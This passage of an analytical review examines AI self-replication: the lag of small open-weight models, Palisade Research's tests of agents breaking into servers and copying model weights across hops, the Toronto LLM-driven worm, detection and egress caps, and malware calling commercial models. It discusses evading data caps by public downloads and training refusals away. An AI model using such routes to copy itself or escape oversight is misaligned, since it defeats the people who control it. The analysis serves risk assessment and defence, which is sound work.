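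The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers to their own questions. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond and 82% on MMLU-Pro. The first frontier model in Epoch's data to do as well on either test was OpenAI's o1, released seven months earlier.

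The three shorter lags are not independent evidence, because the index included the other two tests. None of the four measures was mainly a test of agents. On LM Arena, small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80, so an average lag over the whole period overstates the gap at the end. Epoch took most of its scores from Artificial Analysis and developers, who presumably ran many of the models at higher precision than the 4 bits Epoch assumed when deciding which models would fit.

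The 8,000-token context is a bigger problem for agents. Epoch notes that reasoning models may generate 20,000 tokens for one answer, which would raise the cache from about 7 GB to 16 GB. By the same calculation, the largest model that fits would then fall to about 11 billion parameters on the 24 GB card and 25 billion on the 32 GB card. Newer designs avoid much of this increase in cache size. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, only 16 of the 64 layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so only those layers need a cache that grows with the context.

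Epoch's list of its work on open-weight models has no newer estimate for consumer hardware, but Qwen3.8-27B allows a rough update. According to 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), the model beat Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting on SWE-bench Pro and on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, so the lag on those two tests was just over six months, at the short end of Epoch's range.

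Both comparisons are favourable, and the lag would be longer if measured across all the abilities an agent needs. A 4-bit version may also do slightly worse than the one Alibaba tested. This is less of a concern for Inkling 2 Mini, because Thinking Machines ships its expert weights in a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit formats (Hugging Face, *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup*, 2026).

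### The lag of the largest open-weight models

Most published estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier include models of any size. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a single index that covers models from 2024 onwards. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

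Epoch AI used its own index to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind frontier models, averaging the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the older frontier model was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at cyber security. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

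| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | models that fit one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | any size, general ability | 4 months, or 6 if the open model's score must be higher |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | any size, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | any size, cyber security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
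| *How far behind are open models?* | any size, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | any size, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Part of the spread comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. A snapshot taken soon after a strong release therefore shows a smaller lag than an average over months. The choice of tests also affects the spread. SemiAnalysis rescales the scores in each period so that the best result is 100, to allow for differences in benchmark difficulty.

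The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most here, because an agent on an unfamiliar machine faces something like a private test. If small models fall as much further behind on private tests as open-weight models in general do, Epoch's lag of six or seven months for consumer hardware becomes ten or eleven. That is close to the 12.4 months it found on LM Arena, where the questions also come from outside any published set. A reasonable guess for the lag is a year on unfamiliar tasks and six months on tests like those developers practise on.

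Raschka's three-month figure does not apply to small machines. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 620 GB at 4.5 bits each and fill the memory of eight H100s. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, almost 90 times as many as the 27B version. Anyone can download such a model, but a copy could move only between data-centre machines.

Forecasts that open-weight models will catch up with closed models have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended a trend line and forecast that they would draw level on 3 December 2026. Raschka's post of that date put the gap at 93 days. Mozilla finds that the task length open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, the gap would close in about 11 months, but this estimate also assumes that a trend will continue.

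### How much the harness can supply

Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's skill has to be in its weights. The Fudan group credited its results largely to its harness, and suspected that the companies' own models would have shown more capability with better software. If that is right, a small model with good software around it already has most of what it needs. Sceptics reply that small models do well on tests that resemble their training, and that these gains will not carry over to long, unfamiliar tasks.

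The repair formula shows why a harness could help so much. A model that gets 90% of steps right and notices half its mistakes would finish 20 steps 34% of the time. If the harness checked the result of each command and raised the share of mistakes noticed to 95%, the same model would finish 90% of the time. Installing a replica suits this approach because a program can easily check whether the new model server answers a request, though it can't as easily check whether the machine's owner has noticed something odd.

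Mehboob and colleagues tested a quantized 7B model that failed in 93% of its 345 attempts. All 25 of its successes depended on being able to run its code. Feedback from running the code shows that a program is wrong, but the model still has to work out why.

A harness can also supply knowledge through scripts, instructions or records of earlier work, such as the inherited notes in Zhou and Freeman's tests of a 9B model. But as more of the procedure moves into the harness, the agent becomes more like an ordinary installation script, which has no model to handle machines its author did not anticipate.

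The sceptics' best evidence is the drop in Qwen3.8-27B's score from 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 5.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Longer tasks alone could cause this drop. If each version 4.1 task were equivalent to nine version 2.1 tasks in a row, a model that succeeds at 73% of the shorter tasks would complete about 6% of the longer ones. The newer tasks are probably both longer and harder.

DaisyRose-27B complicates this. RadixArk made it by training Qwen3.8-27B further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The score on the older version rose by only 2.5 points. If the newer tasks were simply nine times as long, that gain should have raised the newer score from 5.6% to about 8%, but it rose to 12.0%, though taking the better of two runs may have inflated that score slightly. The training therefore helped at least as much on the harder tasks as on the familiar ones,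 so the weakness is not a fixed property of models this size. However, the improvement came from changing the weights, and even the improved model failed 88% of the time on the newer tasks.

On these measurements, the sceptics are closer to the truth about unfamiliar work, but a harness can help a lot when a model is already nearly good enough and its mistakes are easy to detect. How far small models can copy themselves also depends on how much the machines differ. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open-weight models for repetitive automation. Copying to many similar servers would be similarly repetitive, since commands that worked once would probably work again. A mixture of old laptops, gaming computers and television boxes would present new problems at almost every hop. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in some of its attempts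 in May 2026, but it was working on prepared test servers.

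## Whole models copied between GPU servers, May 2026

On 7 May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published what seems to be the first test in which an AI agent had to break into a machine before copying a model onto it. The agents in the Fudan tests of 2024 and 2025 already had access to the target machine. Air and colleagues also tested whether a replica could then copy itself to another machine.

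### Two containers and a planted weakness

Each run in the main experiment used one GPU server with two containers. One held the agent and the model files. The other had GPUs free for a replica and ran a small web application in which the researchers had planted one weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, take control of that container, and set up a working model and harness there.

The researchers tested ten models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B ran on two H100s, and three smaller Qwen models, with 27 or 35 billion parameters, each ran on one 80 GB A100. The other six were three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which the researchers accessed through the companies' paid interfaces. The Qwen models used general-purpose coding harnesses that anyone can download. In the Qwen runs, one agent broke in and then started a second agent, with an empty context, to do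 the copying. The commercial models did both in one session.

The researchers tracked eight milestones, four for the break-in (finding the application, getting login details, logging in, taking full control) and four for the copying (finding the model files, moving the weights, starting the model server, getting an answer from it). A run counted as a success if the replica answered a request, whether or not it could have continued the chain.

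Outside experts mostly objected that the targets were too easy. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, comparing the test environments to "soft jelly". In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the agents' work as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each target had a single weakness, lacked the protective layers of a real company's server, and exposed login details that a real application seldom would.

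That makes the break-in rates a poor guide to the real world. It matters less for the copying, since moving 119 GB and starting a model server takes about the same work however the agent got in. The researchers recorded every milestone, so readers can assess the break-ins and the copying separately.

### Success rates, with and without refusals

The table shows the first-hop runs, in which the agent started from the researchers' own container. Air and colleagues exclude runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column includes them.

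| Acting model | Copied model | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Share of non-refusing runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
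| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

These are 618 of the study's runs. Later hops bring the total to 1,153, and the models refused in 517 of them.

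Whether to count refusals depends on the question being asked. Air and colleagues wanted to know what the models could do if they tried, so for their purpose a refusal is a missing measurement. Refusals also depended a good deal on how the researchers worded the task, which they did in 22 ways. In an open-weight model, refusals offer little protection because anyone who has the weights can train them away. A commercial model's refusals are harder to disregard, since its users can't retrain it. Counting refusals changes the study's headline comparison, that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4 at 33%, to 27% for Qwen3.6-27B and 15% for GPT-5.4.

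The 27B model's lead over the 122B model is uncertain because the samples were small and the two models used different harnesses. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47% for the 27B model and from 10% to 33% for the 122B model. Still, there is no sign that the extra 95 billion parameters helped. The dense 27B model also did better than the 35B mixture-of-experts model from the same generation, which is further evidence in favour of a dense design for copying.

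### When one model installs another

In *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), Min explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Opus's 81%, the highest figure in the study, is therefore not a rate of self-replication in the ordinary sense.

A replica that Opus 4.6 installs is a Qwen model, so it attacks the next machine with Qwen's skill rather than Opus's. Opus could keep making first-generation copies, but only while Anthropic left it running. Air and colleagues treat the Opus result as an estimate of what open-weight models will achieve as they approach the current frontier, which is reasonable provided those models stay small enough to run on the target machine.

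A frontier model that escaped human control could not easily take its own weights along, but Air and colleagues suggest that it might install a smaller model instead. The test fits this scenario quite closely, and Opus 4.6 showed that it could do the installation. Watkins told Live Science that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier, could not feasibly copy itself because of the resources it needs. The hardware requirements support his claim, since a 5-trillion-parameter model needs 63 H100s and the test targets had only one or two GPUs.

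### Where the runs failed

The next table shows how the runs progressed through the main milestones. The first column of figures gives the share of non-refusing runs in which the agent took full control of the target. The second is based only on runs in which the agent had found the model files, and each later column only on runs that passed the previous step. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is omitted because it never found the files, though it took control in 9 of 25 runs.

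| Acting model | Took control | Moved the weights | Started the server | Replica answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 27 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 16 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 8 of 35 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 37 | 32 of 37 | 26 of 32 | 6 of 26 |
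| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 29 of 34 |
| GPT-5 | 45 of 47 | 20 of 42 | 0 of 20 | none reached this step |
| GPT-5.1 | 77 of 85 | 22 of 78 | 1 of 22 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 of 36 | 29 of 34 | 12 of 29 | 12 of 12 |

(GPT-5.1 found the files in 78 runs but took control in only 77, because the files were on its own machine and it could look for them before breaking in.)

The commercial models took control of the target in 264 of 277 runs (95%) but produced only 49 working replicas. GPT-5 failed to break in only twice, but it never got a model server running. Nearly all the variation among these models arose after the break-in, so the critics' complaint about soft targets explains little of it.

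The Qwen models failed at different stages. Of the 122B model's 38 failures, 17 came before it had full control, 15 came at the hand-off, when the first agent should have started a second but none ran, and only three came while moving the weights. Qwen3.6-27B got the login details in only 28 of 48 runs. After that, it failed once at the hand-off, never during the transfer, and 11 times after the weights arrived but before the server started.

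Once it had control of the target, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working replica in 16 of 28 runs (57%), and the 122B model did so in 9 of 30. In the Fudan tests of March 2025, Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, but it was given access at the start. The newer models could also gain access themselves. The copying step alone shows no obvious progress among open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, although the tasks differed and the Fudan agents had start-up scripts to work from.

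### Bandwidth or competence

The clearest evidence on whether file size was the obstacle comes from three releases of Claude Opus, which tried to move the same 119 GB over the same kind of connection. Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 8 of 35 runs, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 32 of 37, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in all 35. The improvement therefore came from the model, not from a smaller file or a faster connection.

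Both companies' models show the same shift. Opus 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 together failed at the transfer in 105 runs. The newest model from each company, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had 28 failures between them after the break-in, five of them at the transfer. GPT-5.4 most often failed at starting the server, in 17 of the 29 runs in which the weights had arrived. A faster network would not have helped there, because starting the server involves dealing with software versions, settings and error messages.

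File size still matters a little here because larger files take longer to transfer, and the agent may not wait long enough. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the hand-off to transfers that timed out or to the agent's context filling up, "rather than capability limits". That distinction is hard to accept, because avoiding both problems takes skill. A harness may cut off a command that runs too long, but an agent that knows this can run the transfer in the background and check on it later. It can also keep its session short enough to fit the context. In Qwen3.6-27B's 11 late failures, the weights had already arrived, so a timed-out transfer can't be the cause and a full context is more likely.

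The models that copied themselves may also have had an advantage at the last steps. In the first-hop runs, every server that a Qwen model started answered, compared with six of the 26 that Opus 4.5 started. A Qwen agent could inspect the server it was running on, which was a working model server of the right kind. The Claude and GPT agents had only the stored weights and configuration files to go by.

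Both containers were on the same server, though, so the weights never crossed a real network, and these runs can't show how the agents would have coped with a slow line. Moving 119 GB takes two and a half minutes at 0.8 GB a second, the rate at which the Fudan group's server loaded its model, and 13 hours over a home upload line. The milestones do show that most models failed even when bandwidth hardly limited them, and that the best one had nearly stopped failing by February 2026.

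### Replicas that attack the next machine

To test longer chains with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers saved the state of a target after a successful copy and started the next hop from it, against a new application with a different weakness. The model succeeded on 19% of first hops, 9% of second hops (10 of 114 runs) and 6% of third hops (6 of 94), again excluding refusals.

Because a replica's weights are identical to the original's, the decline has to come from the new targets, the installation that the previous agent left behind, or chance. The replicas took control in 94% and 96% of runs on the later hops, compared with 64% for the original, but they did worse at installing the copy. On the second hop, they moved the weights in 22 of the 49 runs in which they had found them, compared with 9 of 12 on the first.

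Air and colleagues write that replicas mostly kept their ability to spread. That is a fair description of the break-ins but a generous one of the whole process. If the three rates were independent, an unbroken chain of three hops would succeed about once in 900 attempts. The researchers also tested a version in which the copying agent started the next hop itself. This version produced a working replica in 2 of 32 runs with the 122B model and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

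Leaving out refusals is harder to justify for a chain than for a single hop. On the third hop, the 122B model refused in 327 of 421 runs, apparently because of the target's name in its instructions. In the laboratory, the researchers could try again with a different application, but a replica on its own ends its branch of the chain if it refuses. Someone who wanted the chain to continue could, however, retrain the model before releasing it.

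### Three hops across three continents

For a test outside the containers, the researchers rented four machines from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Three had an A100 and the last had an H100. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the Canadian machine, with a single set of instructions, and nobody intervened after that.

The agent broke into the American machine, copied its own weights and harness there, started the replica and passed on the instructions. That replica did the same to the machine in Finland, and the next one to the machine in India. Each machine had a different weakness to find. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last replica was still working.

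That comes to about 54 minutes a hop, though The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives an average of about 50. The original files for Qwen3.6-27B take up 55.6 GB, according to Hugging Face, which hosts them. The next table compares the time each hop took with the ideal transfer time, assuming the agents moved that version.

| Average speed of the connection | Ideal transfer time | Share of a 54-minute hop |
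|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 44 seconds | 1% |
| 1 gigabit a second | 7 minutes 25 seconds | 14% |
| 320 megabits a second | 23 minutes | 43% |
| 138 megabits a second | 54 minutes | 100% |
| 20 megabits a second | 6 hours 10 minutes | nearly seven times as long |

Air and colleagues do not report the connection speeds, but the table implies that the weights moved at an average of at least about 138 megabits a second. Otherwise they could not have made three hops in the time available, even if the agents had done nothing else.

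The true share is probably well above the 1% that a data-centre link suggests. Distance slows a transfer, because the sender can have only a limited amount of data on its way before it has to wait for the other end to confirm receipt. For a single connection,

speed ≤ data in transit ÷ time for a round trip

If a connection can have 6 MB in transit at once and a round trip takes 150 milliseconds, both plausible values for Finland to India, it can carry at most 320 megabits a second, however fast the link at either end. Splitting the file over several connections avoids this limit.

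At a gigabit a second, about 46 minutes of each hop would have gone on tasks other than the transfer, such as finding the weakness, installing software, loading the model and generating text. Generating text alone could account for much of that time. An A100 reads its memory at about 2,000 GB a second, which limits a 55.6 GB model to 36 tokens a second, or about 100,000 tokens in 46 minutes. The 4-bit version of a 27B model (17.6 GB) would raise that limit to 114 tokens a second and cut the gigabit transfer to under two and a half minutes. On good connections, a smaller file would therefore save more time on generating text than on the transfer.

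On home connections, unlike between these servers, transferring the files would take longer than all the other steps. If those steps still took 46 minutes, a hop over a 20-megabit upload line would last about seven hours with the 16-bit files, nearly all of it transfer, and 2 hours 43 minutes with the 4-bit ones. The run across continents shows that distance and borders are a minor obstacle between well-connected servers, but it isn't evidence that the same is true between home computers.

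The run was also a single chain, so it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. Air and colleagues give no success rate for the four-machine version. At the 33% success rate from the containers, three hops in a row would work about once in 27 attempts.

Each machine already held the address of the next. The agent had to work out how to get in, but it did not have to find a target, check that the target had a GPU, or hope that the GPU was free. A free GPU matters because the 16-bit 27B model fills about 70% of an 80 GB card before any memory is used for context. The researchers estimate that an A100 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so its owner has good reason to keep it busy. A replica arriving at a busy card would have to wait or push out the owner's work, which the owner would surely notice.

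### Would anyone notice the transfer?

Nobody was monitoring the test machines. O'Reilly thought that the results would look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, and that sending 100 GB through its network for every new machine would be very easy to notice. Live Science reports that other security experts raised the same objection. Ordinary malware is much smaller. A 10 MB program would be nearly 12,000 times smaller than the 122B model's files.

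Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that a new model server looks like any other. Their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each replica differently, so a detection system has no fixed pattern to look for. In a minority of runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public site instead, so no large file left the first machine. The researchers compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy takes with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant.

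The reply is strongest inside an AI company or a university cluster, where a 119 GB transfer between two GPU servers is ordinary, and weaker for a file going to an unknown server in another country. The ten-day figure is not a very good comparison either, because it covers intrusions of all kinds, including many by people trying to avoid detection, which Palisade's agents had no reason to do and no practice in doing.

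A strict cap on outgoing data would make copying impractical even if nobody recognised the traffic. At the 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example of a restricted research server, transferring the 27B model's files would take nearly 16 years. Few owners of ordinary GPU servers would accept such a cap, since they need to move data in and out. But even a much looser cap of 5 GB an hour (11 megabits a second) would make the transfer take 11 hours, long enough for someone to check an overnight alert in the morning.

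### Finding the next GPU

Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding servers that have a suitable GPU, can be reached from the internet, and are weak enough for today's open-weight models to break into. They did not test this search, and their public simulator of how copies might spread omits it by providing an unlimited supply of targets. According to The Decoder, they also cautioned that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately.

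As an example with invented numbers, say one reachable server in 1,000 had a large enough GPU with room to spare, and an agent could break into one in 100 of those. These conditions multiply, so the agent would have to consider 100,000 servers on average for each successful copy. Using a model that fits on twice as many servers would halve that number, but doubling the transfer speed wouldn't change it.

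File size also affects how many GPUs a copy needs. The 119 GB copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is roughly 8 bits per parameter. The hardware guide in vLLM's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B* (vLLM is the inference software that Palisade's agents installed) recommends eight H100s at 16 bits, four at 8 bits, and a single 80 GB GPU at 4 bits. A developer-forum post, *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B NVFP4 Quantized for DGX Spark*, gives 75.6 GB for a 4-bit version. Palisade used only two H100s at 8 bits, presumably by leaving less memory for context. Going down to 4 bits would save six minutes of transfer at a gigabit a second, but needing one GPU instead of two matters far more to an agent with few targets.

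Air and colleagues also argue that Qwen3.6-27B can achieve the same result on consumer hardware, since it falls under Epoch AI's size limit for a 32 GB gaming card. But that limit leaves room for only a short context, and full contexts were already a common cause of failure on Palisade's 80 GB cards. The 33% success rate on an A100 therefore can't be assumed for a gaming card without testing one.

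Two later studies examined parts of the problem that Palisade had left aside. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an agent that found its own targets on an isolated network of 33 machines, only some of which had GPUs. In October, Zhou and Freeman called data-centre GPUs a clear, high-value target but argued that a replicating model does not strictly need them.

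## Copies that do not carry their own weights, June to November 2026

In most of Palisade's successful runs, the new replica received up to 119 GB of weights from its parent, the machine that created it, and ran them on its own GPU. An agent needs access to a model, but the model can run on another machine, and the weights can come from somewhere other than the parent. These arrangements reduce the data the parent has to send, but they make the replica depend on a borrowed GPU, a public website, a company's servers or days of computation.

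### Borrowing another machine's GPU

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and partner institutions described a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next) that used a language model to choose its actions. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. They had made every machine vulnerable in some way. They ran 15 seven-day trials, and nobody intervened after the start.

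On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%), and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper says that it took control of 73.8% of the network, but that figure comes from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses instead of the 33 machines. The trials reached five generations of copies on average, and two reached seven.

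Five of the 33 machines counted as GPU hosts, where the worm was supposed to install both its harness and an open-weight model. The other 28 received only the harness. A copy on one of those machines ran its commands locally but sent every question to a model on a GPU host, and it could switch to another host if the first was busy or offline. The model, an unnamed release from 2025, needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory, so this arrangement let the worm spread to machines that could not have run the model themselves.

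A copy without a model needs very little bandwidth, but it is not a replica in the strict sense because it can do nothing once the last GPU host is gone. Guan and colleagues say that each target took hundreds of calls to the model. With 500 calls of 10,000 tokens each (both assumed figures), a copy would exchange about 23 MB of text per target, which a 20-megabit-per-second line can send in nine seconds. At that rate, the text exchanged would reach the size of a 4-bit 27B model's file, 17.6 GB, after about 765 targets.

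GPU hosts then limit how many copies can run. In the Toronto setup, an 80 GB A100 could process about three questions at once, and a newer 96 GB card about six, because each question needs its own key-value cache. Agents spend part of their time running commands rather than querying the model, so a GPU can support somewhat more copies, but not hundreds.

The Toronto worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, an average of one new copy every seven hours. Palisade's agents took 54 minutes a hop, but they already had the address of the next machine. Only 44% of the worm's individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, so other copies tried again. Installing the harness was easier and worked on 88% of the machines under the worm's control, partly because the researchers had supplied ready-made installation tools after the model kept making syntax errors.

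### How far the Toronto result depends on its GPUs

During the main trials, the five GPU hosts had no GPUs. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous trials, so they pooled the GPUs outside the simulated network and let the copies send queries there. From the first day, each trial could get answers to about ten queries at a time. The worm therefore never had to capture the computing power it ran on, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the speed they report may be too high as a result.

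A separate test covered the missing step, with real GPUs attached and the agent already in control of the machines. The agent set up a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Installing only the harness succeeded in 30 of 32 (94%). With so few attempts, the true rate for the full setup could plausibly be from 51% to 82%.

These figures allow a rough check on the main trials. If the GPU hosts were as easy to take over as the other machines, the worm would have ended up with its own model on two or three of the five, enough to answer 7 to 14 questions at once. The pool could answer ten. The trials therefore reasonably represent a worm that has already captured a few GPUs, but overstate the capacity of one that is just starting.

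The trials are weaker evidence that the worm would be hard to stop. According to the paper, the worm has no single point of failure, since surviving copies can turn to other GPU hosts. In the main trials, however, every question travelled back through the chain of parents to the first machine, which passed it to the pool. Switching off that machine would presumably have stopped all the copies.

The network was also easy to attack, because none of the machines ran security software and each could reach all the others. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the trials therefore show little about how the worm would find a few weak machines among many well-defended ones.

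They are more confident about the supply of GPUs, and estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory. (The revenue and prices they cite imply 12 to 19 million, and the revenue includes networking equipment.) But many of these GPUs are in a few large companies' clusters, which leaves far fewer in machines that a worm could reach and break into.

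Two kinds of machine can together sustain a spread that neither could sustain alone. A spread dies out if its reproduction number, the average number of further copies that each copy produces, is below one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example involving harmful instructions that pass between AI agents, but the same mathematics applies to models copying themselves. The example has two groups, each with a reproduction number below one by itself. Because each group also infects the other, their combined reproduction number is 1.092.

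For two tiers, the reproduction number is

R = (g + n) ÷ 2 + √(((g − n) ÷ 2)² + x × y)

where each copy on a GPU host produces *g* copies on other GPU hosts and *x* on machines without one, and each copy without a GPU produces *n* copies on machines like its own and *y* on GPU hosts. With invented values of 0.5 for *g*, 0.6 for *n*, 2 for *x* and 0.2 for *y*, the result is 1.18. If defenders halved the worm's success against GPU hosts (*g* and *y*), it would fall to 0.91. Halving its success against the other machines would bring it to 0.86. The effect is similar, but in the Toronto network the first option means protecting five machines and the second means protecting 28.

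Criminals already use models running on other people's machines. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models that their owners have left exposed, then uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The owner pays for the hardware and can switch it off once they notice.

### Downloading the weights from a public site

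A parent can also download the weights from a public site instead of sending them itself. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent got the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, though nobody had suggested this. Air and colleagues saw it most often with Claude Opus 4.6, which worked out that the Qwen model it was supposed to install was publicly available.

Downloading the weights from a public site instead of from the parent does not reduce the total data transferred, because the new machine still receives the whole file. It also saves little time between data-centre servers, but it saves a lot between home machines, especially when one parent creates many replicas. A parent with a 20-megabit upload line would need almost 20 hours to send the 17.6 GB file to ten machines. If each of those machines received data at 100 megabits a second, all ten could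 download the file from a public site at the same time, in 23 minutes.

Downloading also gets around a cap on outgoing data, so a defender would have to look for the transfer at the other end.

In exchange, the replica depends on a website that can block its download. According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Hugging Face already limits free accounts' use over five-minute periods and sets stricter limits for anonymous visitors, whose requests it counts by internet address. These limits would hardly slow a replica that downloads one model, once, from an address the site has not seen before. Hugging Face could remove the model, but that would inconvenience every legitimate user, and anyone who already had the file could publish it elsewhere. The replica also needs the site only until the download finishes.

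A public site can remove modified models with less disruption than original ones. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in most of Palisade's third-hop runs, and a replica that downloads the original weights gets the same tendency to refuse. Someone who had trained the refusals away would have to publish the modified weights for replicas to download, and the site could remove them without affecting many other people.

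### Malware that calls a commercial model

An agent that uses a model hosted by an AI company can copy itself to another machine without copying the model's weights. It only has to copy its harness, which will run on almost any computer. In principle, an agent running on a $55 television box could be as capable as a model that needs 63 H100s.

Some malware already works this way. In June 2025, Google found an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that called the company's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The program was unfinished and could not yet break into anything, and Google disabled the assets behind it. By November, Google was reporting AI-enabled malware in active operations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring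 AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) describes programs that requested new code from Gemini while they were running.

In September 2026, researchers described two programs that left some of their decisions to a model. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) examines a 16.4 MB Windows program that polls up to four commercial models on its next action and carries out the one with the most votes. A home internet connection can upload a file of that size in under seven seconds. The program is meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets without instructions from a human operator. However, the public version contains placeholders instead of access keys, and Fetterman had no confirmation that anyone had used it on real victims.

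The second program, x47.c, is a botnet, a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely. It uses xAI's Grok to choose from a list of predefined actions. The research on it draws on the seller's advertisements, documents and messages, so the product may be less capable than it sounds (Mascellino, 2026, *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods*).

Trend Micro found an even smaller package in the files of a criminal who had used an AI agent to run a botnet's control server. The instructions for the whole operation fit in three text files that print on four pages, and a new AI session could use them to rebuild the server on another machine. At 3,000 characters a page, the files total 12 kilobytes, and the 17.6 GB model file is nearly 1.5 million times larger. A person was in charge, so this was not self-replication, but an agent that could rent a server would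 need to send only these files.

To call a commercial model, a program needs a key, a code that identifies the account to charge. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* points out that malware with a built-in key is fragile, because the provider can revoke the key and cut off access. Keys also make such programs easier to find. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search of a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were accidental leaks in harmless software, but the researchers also found previously unknown malware.

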